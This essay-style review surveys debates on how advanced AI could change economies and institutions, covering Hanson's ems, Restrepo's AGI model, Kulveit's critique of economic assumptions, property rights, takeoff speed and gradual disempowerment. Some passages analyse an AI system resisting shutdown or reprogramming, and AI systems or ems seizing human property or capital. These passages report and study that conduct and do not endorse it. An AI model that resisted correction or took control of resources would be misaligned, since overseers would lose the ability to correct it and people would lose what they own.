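If some comparison is unavoidable, the choice of comparison matters a great deal. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, compares AI with the great inventions of the past two hundred years and argues that none of them led to widespread job losses or social instability. It accepts that this record would be much less reassuring if AI were unique, but denies that it is. The record is less benign than this suggests. Britain's handloom weavers lost most of their income and then their trade, and the eventual gains came too late to help them.

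Other comparisons are bleaker. In a working paper presented at the Hoover Institution, Matthew Lowenstein compares people under superintelligent AI to horses under people, and argues that neither trade nor competition between AI systems is likely to protect us. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* finds historical analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence, many of them cases in which a stronger, better organised group took over. Such cases are easy to find if one searches for them, as are successful inventions.

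Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are largely disputes about the history of technology. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and sceptics. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stall.

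One of their cases is the argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who believes that technology as a whole grows exponentially, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth follows an S-curve and levels off. Much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis. The same data can support both views because the two curves start out nearly alike. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 and grows at almost the same pace at first but can never exceed 100. After three years they are at 8 and about 7.5, a difference that would be hard to detect in rough data. After seven years they are at 128 and about 56. Forecasts based on an S-curve can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

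Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have the heavier burden of proof, since they must defend non-biological intelligence, a stable long-run pattern in history and exponential progress all at once. But transformationalists don't need to defend all three. Someone can expect AGI because one technology will probably keep improving for a few more years, without believing in any law of history. Some of the dispute has also become easier to settle by observation since January 2025. For example, people no longer need a philosophy of intelligence to judge whether a machine can produce original mathematics. Observation can't yet settle most of the dispute over how such abilities will change who makes decisions and who gets what, so Fisher and Severini's description still mostly fits those questions.

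The 2026 post *But AI is Different*, by an anonymous author, attacks the transformationalists more directly. Whenever a historical comparison suggests that the risk is low, they can reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would be different. If someone points out that people have controlled other people for millennia, they can say that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. They can also say that it would find a way round the bottlenecks that real projects run into. The post calls this premise "self-sealing" because no evidence about existing systems can count against a future system assumed to have whatever abilities the argument needs.

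It also attributes the enormous spread in expert estimates of catastrophe to this premise. To see how this could happen, suppose two people both put the risk at 1% if AI is like earlier technologies and 50% if it isn't. If one thinks there is a 2% chance that AI is different in the relevant way and the other thinks there is a 50% chance, their overall estimates are about 2% and 25.5%, even if they agree on every fact about current models.

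*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, producing models so capable that claims about what AI can't do become irrelevant. This argument dismisses most present evidence about AI's limits, but it can still be tested. The group expects the loop within two to ten years, and if none has begun by then, the prediction will have failed.

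The best reply to *But AI is Different* is a comment beneath it signed by Luci, a self-described AI agent. Luci argues that if nobody can be confident that AI differs from past technologies, nobody can be confident that it resembles them either. Both sides should then be very uncertain, and the post gives no reason to treat "AI is the same" as the default. Another commenter adds that electricity and television had no way to automate all intellectual work, while AI has an obvious one, so their record is weak evidence about whether AI will do it. The same commenter thinks past technologies are a pretty good guide to how AI will spread through the economy.

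Gradual impacts wouldn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, though. As *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, a slow change can still be different in kind.

A comparison can therefore support a prediction only if the old case and the new one share the relevant mechanism, which has to be checked for each prediction separately. For example, railways increased the demand for horses for decades, because people and goods still had to get to and from the station. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over the remaining work. Demand for Britain's hand weavers also boomed before it collapsed. In both cases, demand lasted until machines could do the next step. This is a good reason not to treat today's demand for programmers who supervise AI as proof of lasting demand. Horses are a much weaker guide to what would happen to those programmers if that demand ended, because people can vote,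 own shares and claim pensions.

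## How far does existing social science apply to a society with advanced AI?

The economist Robin Hanson has made the most thorough attempt to describe an AI society using existing theory. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* assumes one new technology and applies standard physics, economics and sociology to it step by step. He tries not to be creative, because he wants to know what ordinary academic theory implies about an unusual case. Economists have since taken a similar approach in more formal models of AGI. Critics reply that advanced AI would change conditions that economic theory assumes, such as who buys goods and who enforces ownership.

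### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

Hanson's technology is the brain emulation, or em. Engineers scan a person's brain, record its cells and connections, and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. The em behaves much like the original person and can do the same office job. Anyone who has the file and a suitable computer can copy the em, including its memories and skills.

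Some invented figures show how copying leads to low wages. Suppose an em produces work worth £30 an hour, and its hardware, power and cooling cost £2 an hour. Whoever runs another copy gains £28 an hour, so people keep making copies. Each extra copy does slightly less valuable work than the last, because earlier ones have taken the best jobs. Copying stays profitable until the newest em's work is worth only about £2 an hour, and competition between identical workers pulls everyone's wage down to that level. Skill doesn't keep an em's wage higher, because an employer can copy an em that already has the skill. Hanson therefore expects manual and professional jobs to pay about the same.

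Most people might refuse to live like this, but the argument requires only that a few agree to. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, who would be very capable and love their jobs.

Malthus described much the same mechanism for humans, whose numbers grew until wages fell to subsistence. Rich countries escaped because output grew faster than population. Ems could multiply as fast as factories built computers, so they could not escape this way unless governments everywhere limited copying. Hanson doubts that people can coordinate well enough to do that.

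Hanson's argument about wages uses a mechanism, but he also relies on some patterns without one. By his estimates, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry. The first change multiplied the growth rate by 250 and the second by about 67. If the next change multiplies it by a factor in that range, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson admits that he takes such patterns from only a few data points and understands them poorly. Someone could accept his argument about em wages and still ignore this forecast.

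The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2016 review of the book for Econlib, objected that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but quietly assumes that ems are as human as anyone else. Hanson calls ems the reader's descendants. Caplan thinks that term belongs to the biological humans alive at the same time, about whom Hanson writes very little. In Hanson's scenario, these humans can't earn wages, and most live comfortably on their investments far from the em cities. Caplan thinks an author who was neutral about what ems are would have given half the book to these people.

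Most of the psychology and sociology Hanson uses comes from studies of ordinary people. Caplan argues that if employers choose whom to copy, they will choose humble workaholics with little personal life, and evidence about people in general will be a poor guide to them. He also criticises Hanson's view that employers would seldom use pain to motivate ems, which Hanson bases on how rarely employers in advanced industries use it now. Caplan answers that these employers avoid pain because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's and Hitler's forced-labour systems, where workers couldn't quit, used it freely. The modern pattern may therefore not extend to ems, who might not have the right to quit.

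### Restrepo's model of AGI

A model can avoid the question of whether AI systems are people by treating them as a way of using computers. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, takes this approach. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic. His model has two inputs, human labour and compute (the total computing power available). For each kind of work,

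amount done = human labour + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one unit of labour)

AGI means that every kind of work can be done with a finite amount of compute, though the amount may be so large that using a person makes more sense. The other main assumption is that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. He lists producing energy, moving goods and doing science as likely examples. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without becoming enormously expensive. He suggests hospitality, the arts, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

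In this model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. If only people produced energy, for example, the supply would depend on a fixed number of workers while compute expanded the rest of the economy. Energy would eventually become valuable enough to justify using compute to produce it. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth the compute he or she saves. If replacing someone takes ten units of compute, that person adds as much to output as ten more units would, and earns as much as those units do.

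In this invented example, all work is bottleneck work. There are 100 workers, replacing each one takes ten units of compute, and each unit produces £2 an hour.

| Compute in the economy (units) | Total output (£ an hour) | Wage per worker (£ an hour) | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 10% |
| 99,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 1% |

The wage stays at £20 while output rises fifty-fold. Nobody becomes poorer, but almost all the new income goes to whoever owns the compute. Supplementary work doesn't change this. People may keep those jobs for ever, but employers would automate the work if pay rose above the cost of replacing the workers.

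Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce goods as before. They would earn at least their old wages there, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a whole at least that much to keep them. People with particular skills may still lose badly. The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A farming town could ignore AI only if it kept its fields, and the owners of data centres might outbid it for the land. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in that case, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

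Hanson and Restrepo both describe economies in which no worker can earn more than a replacement costs to run, but they reach very different conclusions about wages. Restrepo's workers still do as well as before because they could always go back to producing without AI, while biological humans in Hanson's future can't earn a living by working.

The result about labour's share describes a distant limit. Restrepo puts the compute needed to match one person at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and the world's current capacity, from a 2023 estimate, at about 10^21. Matching all eight billion people would therefore take between 8,000 and 8 million times current capacity. Compute would have to double 13 to 23 times to reach that level, at which point labour's share would have fallen to half. That might take decades, or much less if AI systems need far less computing than a brain does. Restrepo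 expects the world's capacity to reach as much as 10^54 eventually, so on his assumptions labour's share will keep falling.

The path to that limit depends on which input is scarce. If AI can already do a task but compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but the necessary algorithms don't exist yet, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay, while people whose tasks AI still can't do earn large temporary premiums.

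### What economists may be assuming

Jan Kulveit, who with Rose Hadshar proposed that there will be many AI transitions, argued in February 2026 that most economic modelling of a world after AGI is irrelevant or misleading. He thinks the mathematics is usually right, but the hard part is choosing what to keep when reducing a very complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. With earlier technologies, economists could usually assume that the basic structure of the economy would survive. Kulveit thinks advanced AI may change that structure, including parts so familiar that nobody lists them as assumptions.

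Kulveit's two examples are Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and, from the opposite end of the debate, Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Trammell and Patel argue that full automation will probably make inequality grow without end. Kulveit thinks both works depend on unstated assumptions that are very unlikely to hold.

Economists normally assume that consumers are human. Companies seek profits, but these eventually reach people who spend them. If AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption too. This could happen without any AI disobeying anyone. Kulveit imagines a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI systems in charge because people would be less reliable, and lets the foundation reinvest all its earnings. The foundation does exactly what its founder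 asked, yet none of its income reaches a person, and the founder may come to regret it.

Standard models also take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares humans dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with parents. The child has real preferences, but the parents can change most of them, often just by explaining what will happen next. The law therefore gives children protections that adults don't have. If adults came to need similar protection, economists could no longer treat people's choices as good evidence of their interests. This problem is a matter of degree, since advertisers already shape what people want and broadly liberal countries already restrict gambling and addictive drugs. Kulveit thinks economists' existing research on how children acquire preferences from their parents could be useful here.

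The idea of a firm may change as well. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase explained that firms exist because giving an employee instructions is sometimes cheaper than negotiating a contract for each task. A firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it on the market. AI could make both much cheaper, and Coase's theory alone does not determine whether firms would then grow, shrink or lose their clear boundaries. Fraud might instead make markets more expensive to use. One of Kulveit's readers mentioned a simulated business contest in which a rival asked an AI agent to recommend good suppliers, and the agent passed on the details of scammers.

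Any model of competition needs a number of competitors, but AIs are hard to count. A person is one agent, while an AI system can run as a thousand copies, which people might later modify separately or merge. Lawyers have the same difficulty when they want to know whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company called an A-corp, which gives the law an identifiable unit even if nobody can say how many AIs work inside it. People solved a similar problem for large groups of humans by inventing the corporation. A-corps might be enough for contracts and lawsuits, but we still wouldn't know whether fifty A-corps running copies of one model were really competing.

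Finally, economists distinguish capital, which people own and can produce more of, from labour, which people do and nobody can own. A tractor is capital because it makes hardly any decisions and can't learn a new job. AI systems can multiply as fast as factories build hardware, but they also make decisions and learn, as workers do. The distinction has failed before, since enslaved people did the work of labourers while the law treated them as property. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) share this concern in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, complaining that most models still treat AI as a substitute for labour or as a complement to human judgement, which the models leave unexplained.

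### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Comparative advantage is the usual reason for expecting people to keep paid work even if AI does everything better. Suppose a lawyer types twice as fast as a secretary. The lawyer earns £200 an hour in court, and the secretary earns £20. An hour spent typing would save the lawyer £40 in secretarial wages but lose £200 in fees, so both gain if the secretary does the typing.

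This works because the lawyer can't type and appear in court at the same time. Now suppose the lawyer can run a copy for £1 an hour. The copy does an hour's worth of the secretary's typing in half an hour, for 50p, while the original stays in court. The lawyer will then pay the secretary at most 50p an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, because there is a wage at which both sides gain, but the secretary can't live on it. Kulveit points out that the theory would hold even at one ten-thousandth of the legal minimum wage. At that level, small inconveniences such as waiting for a slow human would be enough to end the job.

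Restrepo's model already allows for this. When one trading partner is large enough, it produces everything that matters, and its costs determine what the smaller partner can charge. So copying is consistent with the economics of trade, but it refutes the common inference that a comparative advantage guarantees a decent wage. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) defends the view that AGI won't make human labour worthless, but notes that horses must have had some comparative advantage over engines too.

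How far wages would fall depends on the cost of running a copy, including the computing it needs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in June 2026 that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out and the world had far more computing power. The rent had risen because better models could do more valuable work on the same chip. While that continues, running a copy of the lawyer takes up computing power that could do other valuable work, so the secretary's position is less hopeless than my 50p figure suggests.

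In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) think AI's time might become so valuable that it would make sense to leave lesser tasks to people for longer than many expect. In an online discussion of the paper, they note that manufacturing's share of the economy shrank as it became more productive, because its goods became cheap. Work that machines can't do can then take a growing share of spending. A commenter replied that machines will eventually be able to do all such work, because someone can build new hardware and start another AGI whenever a human charges more than that would cost.

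The commenter may be wrong about work that people value because a human does it. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described an experiment to Patel in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a one-off print if they thought a person had made it. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot, while bids for the AI-made one didn't change. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. No amount of computing can supply that, so Restrepo's assumption that compute can replace all work would fail for such jobs. (Restrepo expects enough computing to make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor.)

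Whether this saves labour's share of income depends on what people buy as they grow richer. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that automation would give people all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors created countless new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this to happen again. Imas says economists don't have the data to know, because nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved in most jobs.

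### Would ten assumptions all hold?

Kulveit illustrates his criticism with a hypothetical analysis that makes ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right. A mistake in any of them could reverse the result. He concludes that the analysis holds in 0.6% of possible worlds (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006).

But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the assumptions are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. Independence is unlikely for a set that includes secure property, working courts and human control of companies. Suppose existing institutions have a 62.5% chance of surviving, and each assumption has a 90% chance of being right if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Each assumption alone still has a 60% chance of being right, but the chance that all ten hold is about 22%, some 36 times Kulveit's figure.

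Dependence between assumptions can also make them less likely to all hold. Kulveit complains that some models combine conflicting assumptions, such as cheap copying of AI and a comparative advantage that keeps human wages high. If two of the ten assumptions can't both be true, the chance that all ten hold is zero.

A failed assumption doesn't always overturn the conclusion either. An argument with ten assumptions may need only three of them, and the chance that all three hold is 21.6% even if they are independent. The calculation is a good reason to distrust a long chain of guesses presented as a forecast, but we can't use it to judge how reliable a particular model is until we work out which assumptions each conclusion needs.

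### Will people keep what they own?

The assumption about property matters most for the overlap between old and new orders. If wages lose their importance, people will depend on what they own or on what owners and governments give them. Most economic models assume that courts will enforce ownership.

Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI and society, argued in an essay at the end of 2024 that existing capital will matter more after AGI. Outstanding talent is hard to buy today because it is scarce, investors can't easily recognise it, and the most gifted people often care more about their own projects than about pay. AI would remove these obstacles, because anyone with enough money could run as many copies of the best system as they liked. People with money could then buy results directly, while people without it would lose their main way of rising. Laine worries that society would become static,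 with a person's status depending on advantages from before AGI, such as having an uncle who worked at OpenAI.

Laine argues that a guaranteed income would keep people fed but wouldn't restore their influence. States have treated ordinary people better since industrialisation partly because a strong economy needed educated workers. Rulers also had to listen when workers went on strike or part of the army threatened a coup. Once AI runs the economy and the army, rulers lose these reasons to care what people want. This argument is part of the case for gradual disempowerment.

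Kulveit's view of property creates a problem for Laine's claim about capital. Owning shares often just means that a company or state keeps an entry in a database. The entry has force only while a government can detect violations and is able and willing to punish them. If AI gives rulers less reason to care about citizens, it also gives them less reason to respect a pensioner's shares. Laine's argument therefore applies better to the people who control data centres and armies than to savers in general. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly asks Trammell and Patel why anyone should expect property rights to hold for people who claim to own whole galaxies.

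Hanson notes that societies don't kill their retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten legal and financial systems that everyone uses. If ems depend on the same systems as humans, he argues, they may hesitate to seize human property for the same reason. Caplan answers that ems think so fast that a human year contains millennia of their history. Even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculates a chance of about 40% that this happens within a single human year.

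Caplan's figure requires about 100 generations a year. Hanson's typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so a year contains only 40 generations of 25 subjective years each, and the chance falls to 18%, which is still alarming. Caplan's calculation also treats the risk in each generation as independent, although a rule that has lasted for many generations may become harder to overturn.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, develops the idea of shared dependence in episode 48 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2026). He argues that fear of being next keeps the other 49 American states from amending the constitution to divide up Alaska's property, worth perhaps a trillion dollars. He thinks AI systems with property rights would protect human property for the same reason. Filan objected that AI systems could take property only from those who produce nothing, which would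 leave every productive AI safe. Assadi replied that today's productive AI will one day be obsolete and will still want to keep its savings.

Assadi's historical evidence is war communism, the Bolshevik policy of confiscating land and factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But the country was also in a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work it needed, whereas Filan's objection concerns people whose work nobody needs. A closer comparison is Henry VIII's seizure of the English monasteries in the 1530s, after which the buyers of monastic land held it securely. Owners can apparently tolerate the expropriation of one group if they are confident that they belong to another. Assadi's argument therefore holds only if AI systems can't be sure which group will be expropriated next.

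The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI systems to have rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages, because they think trade can prevent conflict. The law currently treats an AI system as its company's property. Suppose a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The company has good reason to shut down or reprogram the first system, and a capable system pursuing its own goals has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off with peace.

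They argue that a promise not to shut AI systems down wouldn't help much, because humans couldn't credibly commit to keeping it as the systems became more powerful. Ordinary contracts are easier to trust because each one is small and a court can enforce it. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a medicine. Property rights let AI systems keep what they earn, which also gives them something to lose if they break the law.

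The peace depends on how much trade is worth. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 units once, peaceful trade is worth 1 unit a year, and each side values next year's gains at 95% of this year's. Trade is then worth 20 units in total, so attacking is a mistake. If human labour becomes so replaceable that trade with people is worth only 0.3 units a year, the total falls to 6, and attacking is worth more than trading. Cheap copying therefore weakens the case for both peace and human wages. Assadi's version avoids this weakness because people can live entirely on what they own, but it depends more heavily on the fear of being the next target.

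Giving AI systems property could reduce the human share. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems can own capital, they will end up controlling all of it, because those that aim to do so will earn the best returns. *How to Count AIs* prefers human owners for its A-corps, and suggests that an owner might pay an AI a "salary" by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. People would also keep the power to vote and regulate. Leaving ownership unsettled would cause other problems. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that people neglect property when its ownership is unclear and can't borrow against it. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* supports property and contract rights for AGI on economic grounds, in the hope of faster progress.

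Laine's claim about capital is fairly safe during the overlap period, because human judges, police and soldiers still enforce ownership, and the governments that direct them still need human workers and taxpayers. The claim becomes weaker as AI takes over those jobs, so a long record of secure property doesn't prove that property will stay secure afterwards.

### Wider models and narrower ones

Kulveit thinks there are two sound ways to reason about a world after AGI. One is to widen the analysis. If a forecast depends on property, the forecaster has to consider government, and if government depends on force, military technology as well. He thinks anyone making predictions or giving policy advice needs to do this, however difficult it is. The other is to study one narrow question and state clearly where the answer applies. He objects when people build a narrow model and present its result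 as a forecast for the whole world.

Some economists largely agree. One who works on AGI told Kulveit that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish. Imas told Patel that economists' individual forecasts aren't very useful, and that he and Trammell have no political economy in their models. Imas would start from a possible outcome, such as labour receiving no income, and use a model to find what could produce it and which data would show it early. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht also wants economists to derive such an outcome from supply and demand before they discuss its consequences.

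Imas likes to cite the economist David Ricardo as a warning. Ricardo at first expected the machines of the Industrial Revolution to benefit everyone, and later feared that they would leave workers unemployed. He was right that machines would take over the jobs he knew, but he missed that cheaper goods would leave people with more money for services, which created new jobs. Kulveit could fairly reply that those jobs went to people only because no machine could do them.

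In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) widen the analysis as Kulveit asks. They compare ways of sharing AI's gains by how much control each gives to citizens. A basic income gives citizens little control beyond their votes, a state investment fund gives somewhat more, and shares held in their own names give more still. At the extreme, each citizen would own some equipment and have a switch to turn it off, and this ability would replace the power to strike.

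They also think Laine's kind of pessimism may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour employers don't value much. This is good evidence that such payments don't require the recipients to work. It is weaker evidence about a society in which almost nobody works, because today's pensioners can vote, and the states that pay them depend on working taxpayers, many of whom expect to become pensioners.

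Other readers of Kulveit's essay wanted an example of a model whose conclusion fails once AI systems consume goods or influence people's preferences. One of them argued that predictions of a shrinking labour share seem to hold under both changes. Kulveit tests a model by asking economists whether AI systems are agents in it, how these systems consume, whether they own capital, and what kind of government the model requires. The table applies those questions to Hanson and Restrepo.

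| Question | Hanson's ems | Restrepo's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Are AI systems agents? | Yes, with human minds | No, they are a use of compute |
| Do they consume? | Yes, mainly hardware, energy and cooling | Not separately from the rest of the economy |
| Do they own capital? | They can | The model doesn't specify who owns compute |
| What must government do? | Enforce property, without limiting copying | Keep markets competitive and enforce property |

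One of Restrepo's two main results is that labour's share of income falls towards zero. This holds whether people, states or AI systems own the compute, provided that compute can replace all work and keeps growing. The other result, that workers keep their old wages, holds only if they could still choose to produce things without AI, and for that they need land that nobody can take from them.

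## Will AI change society suddenly or gradually?

An economy could take ten years or a hundred to reach the state that Restrepo's model describes, and the slower change would give people much more opportunity to respond. Disputes about the pace of AI's effects are hard to settle partly because some participants are talking about what AI systems will be able to do, and others about what hospitals and parliaments will do with them.

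### Measuring sudden change

An AI "takeoff" is the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified possible takeoffs as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). The start and end of a takeoff would be hard to identify, so in 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a test that uses economic statistics. By his criterion, as quoted by AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

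"Slow" is relative here. World output grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

The online post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the difficulty using the example of an economy in which AI can fully replace people and AI output triples every year. The table shows such an economy over time, with human output fixed at 100.

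| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would rise by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. People in either economy would go from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling within three or four years, so the distinction would hardly matter to them.

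Christiano's test also leaves out institutions. A country could double its output by building data centres while its courts and elections worked as before. Governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989 without a surge in output. Similarly, a small group could use AI to seize power long before growth accelerated.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a test based on how institutions respond. If labour markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years, its arrival continues the pattern of earlier technologies. If AI overwhelms them within months, it is probably a break from that pattern. Comparing the speed of a change with the time people need to respond seems right, but most realistic cases fall between these two outcomes. By Ogburn's count, American law took about half a century to adapt to factory accidents, so even adapting within years would be unusually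 quick.

A change can be called sudden for a group of people if most of it happens in less time than they need to respond. A change that takes five years could therefore be gradual for a software company but sudden for a legislature. The answer also depends on what is changing, since AI's capabilities, its adoption by organisations, the institutions that govern people's lives and the politics around all of these may each change at a different pace.

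### A century of progress in a few years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects very fast progress once "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that such a system would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

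Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days. Cells grow at their own speed, physicists can't choose between theories without data from bigger particle accelerators, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits also slow change. He expects these obstacles to hold AI back a great deal at first, but he thinks AI will gradually find ways around many of them.

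Amodei bases his estimate for biology on how discoveries happen. He thinks more than half of all progress in the field comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. Some discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is scarcer than laboratory time, and that enough of it could increase the rate of major discoveries tenfold. He doubts it could increase the rate a hundredfold, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

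The evidence about talent is weaker than he suggests. A few people might make most of the discoveries because they have the best laboratories and the easiest access to funding, and almost any discovery looks overdue in hindsight.

Some readers think Amodei's forecast is too slow. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he gives no reason why AI would stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei writes in a footnote on this point that AI will probably help build better AI, but that each further gain in intelligence will bring less benefit.

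He also chose a favourable field. As he points out, patients generally get new medicines once someone has developed them, whereas nuclear power and supersonic flight worked technically but had much less impact than they could have. His argument about biology therefore doesn't show that schools or courts would change at the same speed.

Amodei pays more attention to slow institutions in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). A drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators, and he thinks AI will "jam or overload" this system unless governments reform it. At that pace, a drug that entered testing in the fourth year of a compressed decade would reach patients after the decade ended. He also worries that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the time Congress takes to pass a law. He predicts sudden change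 mainly in capability and research, and fears that government will be too slow to keep up.

### Bottlenecks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A company can release a product worldwide in a day, but people still need time to change how they work and to learn what the product gets wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't predicting that AI will have small effects, since they call even electricity a "normal" technology.

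A slow step takes up more of the total time as the other steps in a process get faster. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI cuts discovery to two weeks, testing still takes eight years, so the whole process is only about a third shorter.

Bottlenecks that limit capacity spread a sudden change out over time, while those that impose a fixed delay only postpone it. Suppose testing a drug takes eight years, 50 drugs finish testing each year, and AI suddenly produces ten times as many good candidates. If there are enough patients and staff to test them all, approvals stay at 50 a year for eight years and then jump to 500. If there are only enough to test 60 a year, approvals rise slightly and the queue grows. Courts and hospitals probably impose both fixed delays and capacity limits. Bottlenecks are strong evidence against rapid effects in the first few years,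 but they support a prediction of decades of steady change only where capacity is limited and hard to expand.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a newer version of this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks to that transformation. People in one corner expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI and the bottlenecks seriously. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than AI progress will.

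Kapoor and colleagues also think that finding a bottleneck should be the start of an analysis. If clinical trials delay new medicines, researchers should ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the tests. Amodei makes nearly the same proposal. Kapoor and colleagues use his prediction of compressed progress to illustrate the corner that often ignores bottlenecks, but his essays discuss them at length. He and Kapoor's group disagree mainly about how much AI can do to remove bottlenecks, and how soon.

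There is also some disagreement about AI's capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. Mathematics, where AI has made its most famous discoveries, is the clearest example of the first kind. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, and repeated acceptances would weaken their case.

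*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the historical comparison with the personal computer, which people had to buy. It instead compares AI's spread with that of search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years. Those comparisons would shorten the forecast for adoption, but they don't show how quickly a hospital can reorganise itself, since using a search engine rarely required anyone to redesign an organisation.

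### Gradual disempowerment

Suppose the bottleneck view is right and AI spreads slowly through institutions that people still run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could still permanently lose control of their future, even if no AI system seizes power and there is no sudden jump in capability.

Their argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people, as Laine described in the case of rulers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every modern state so far has needed its people.

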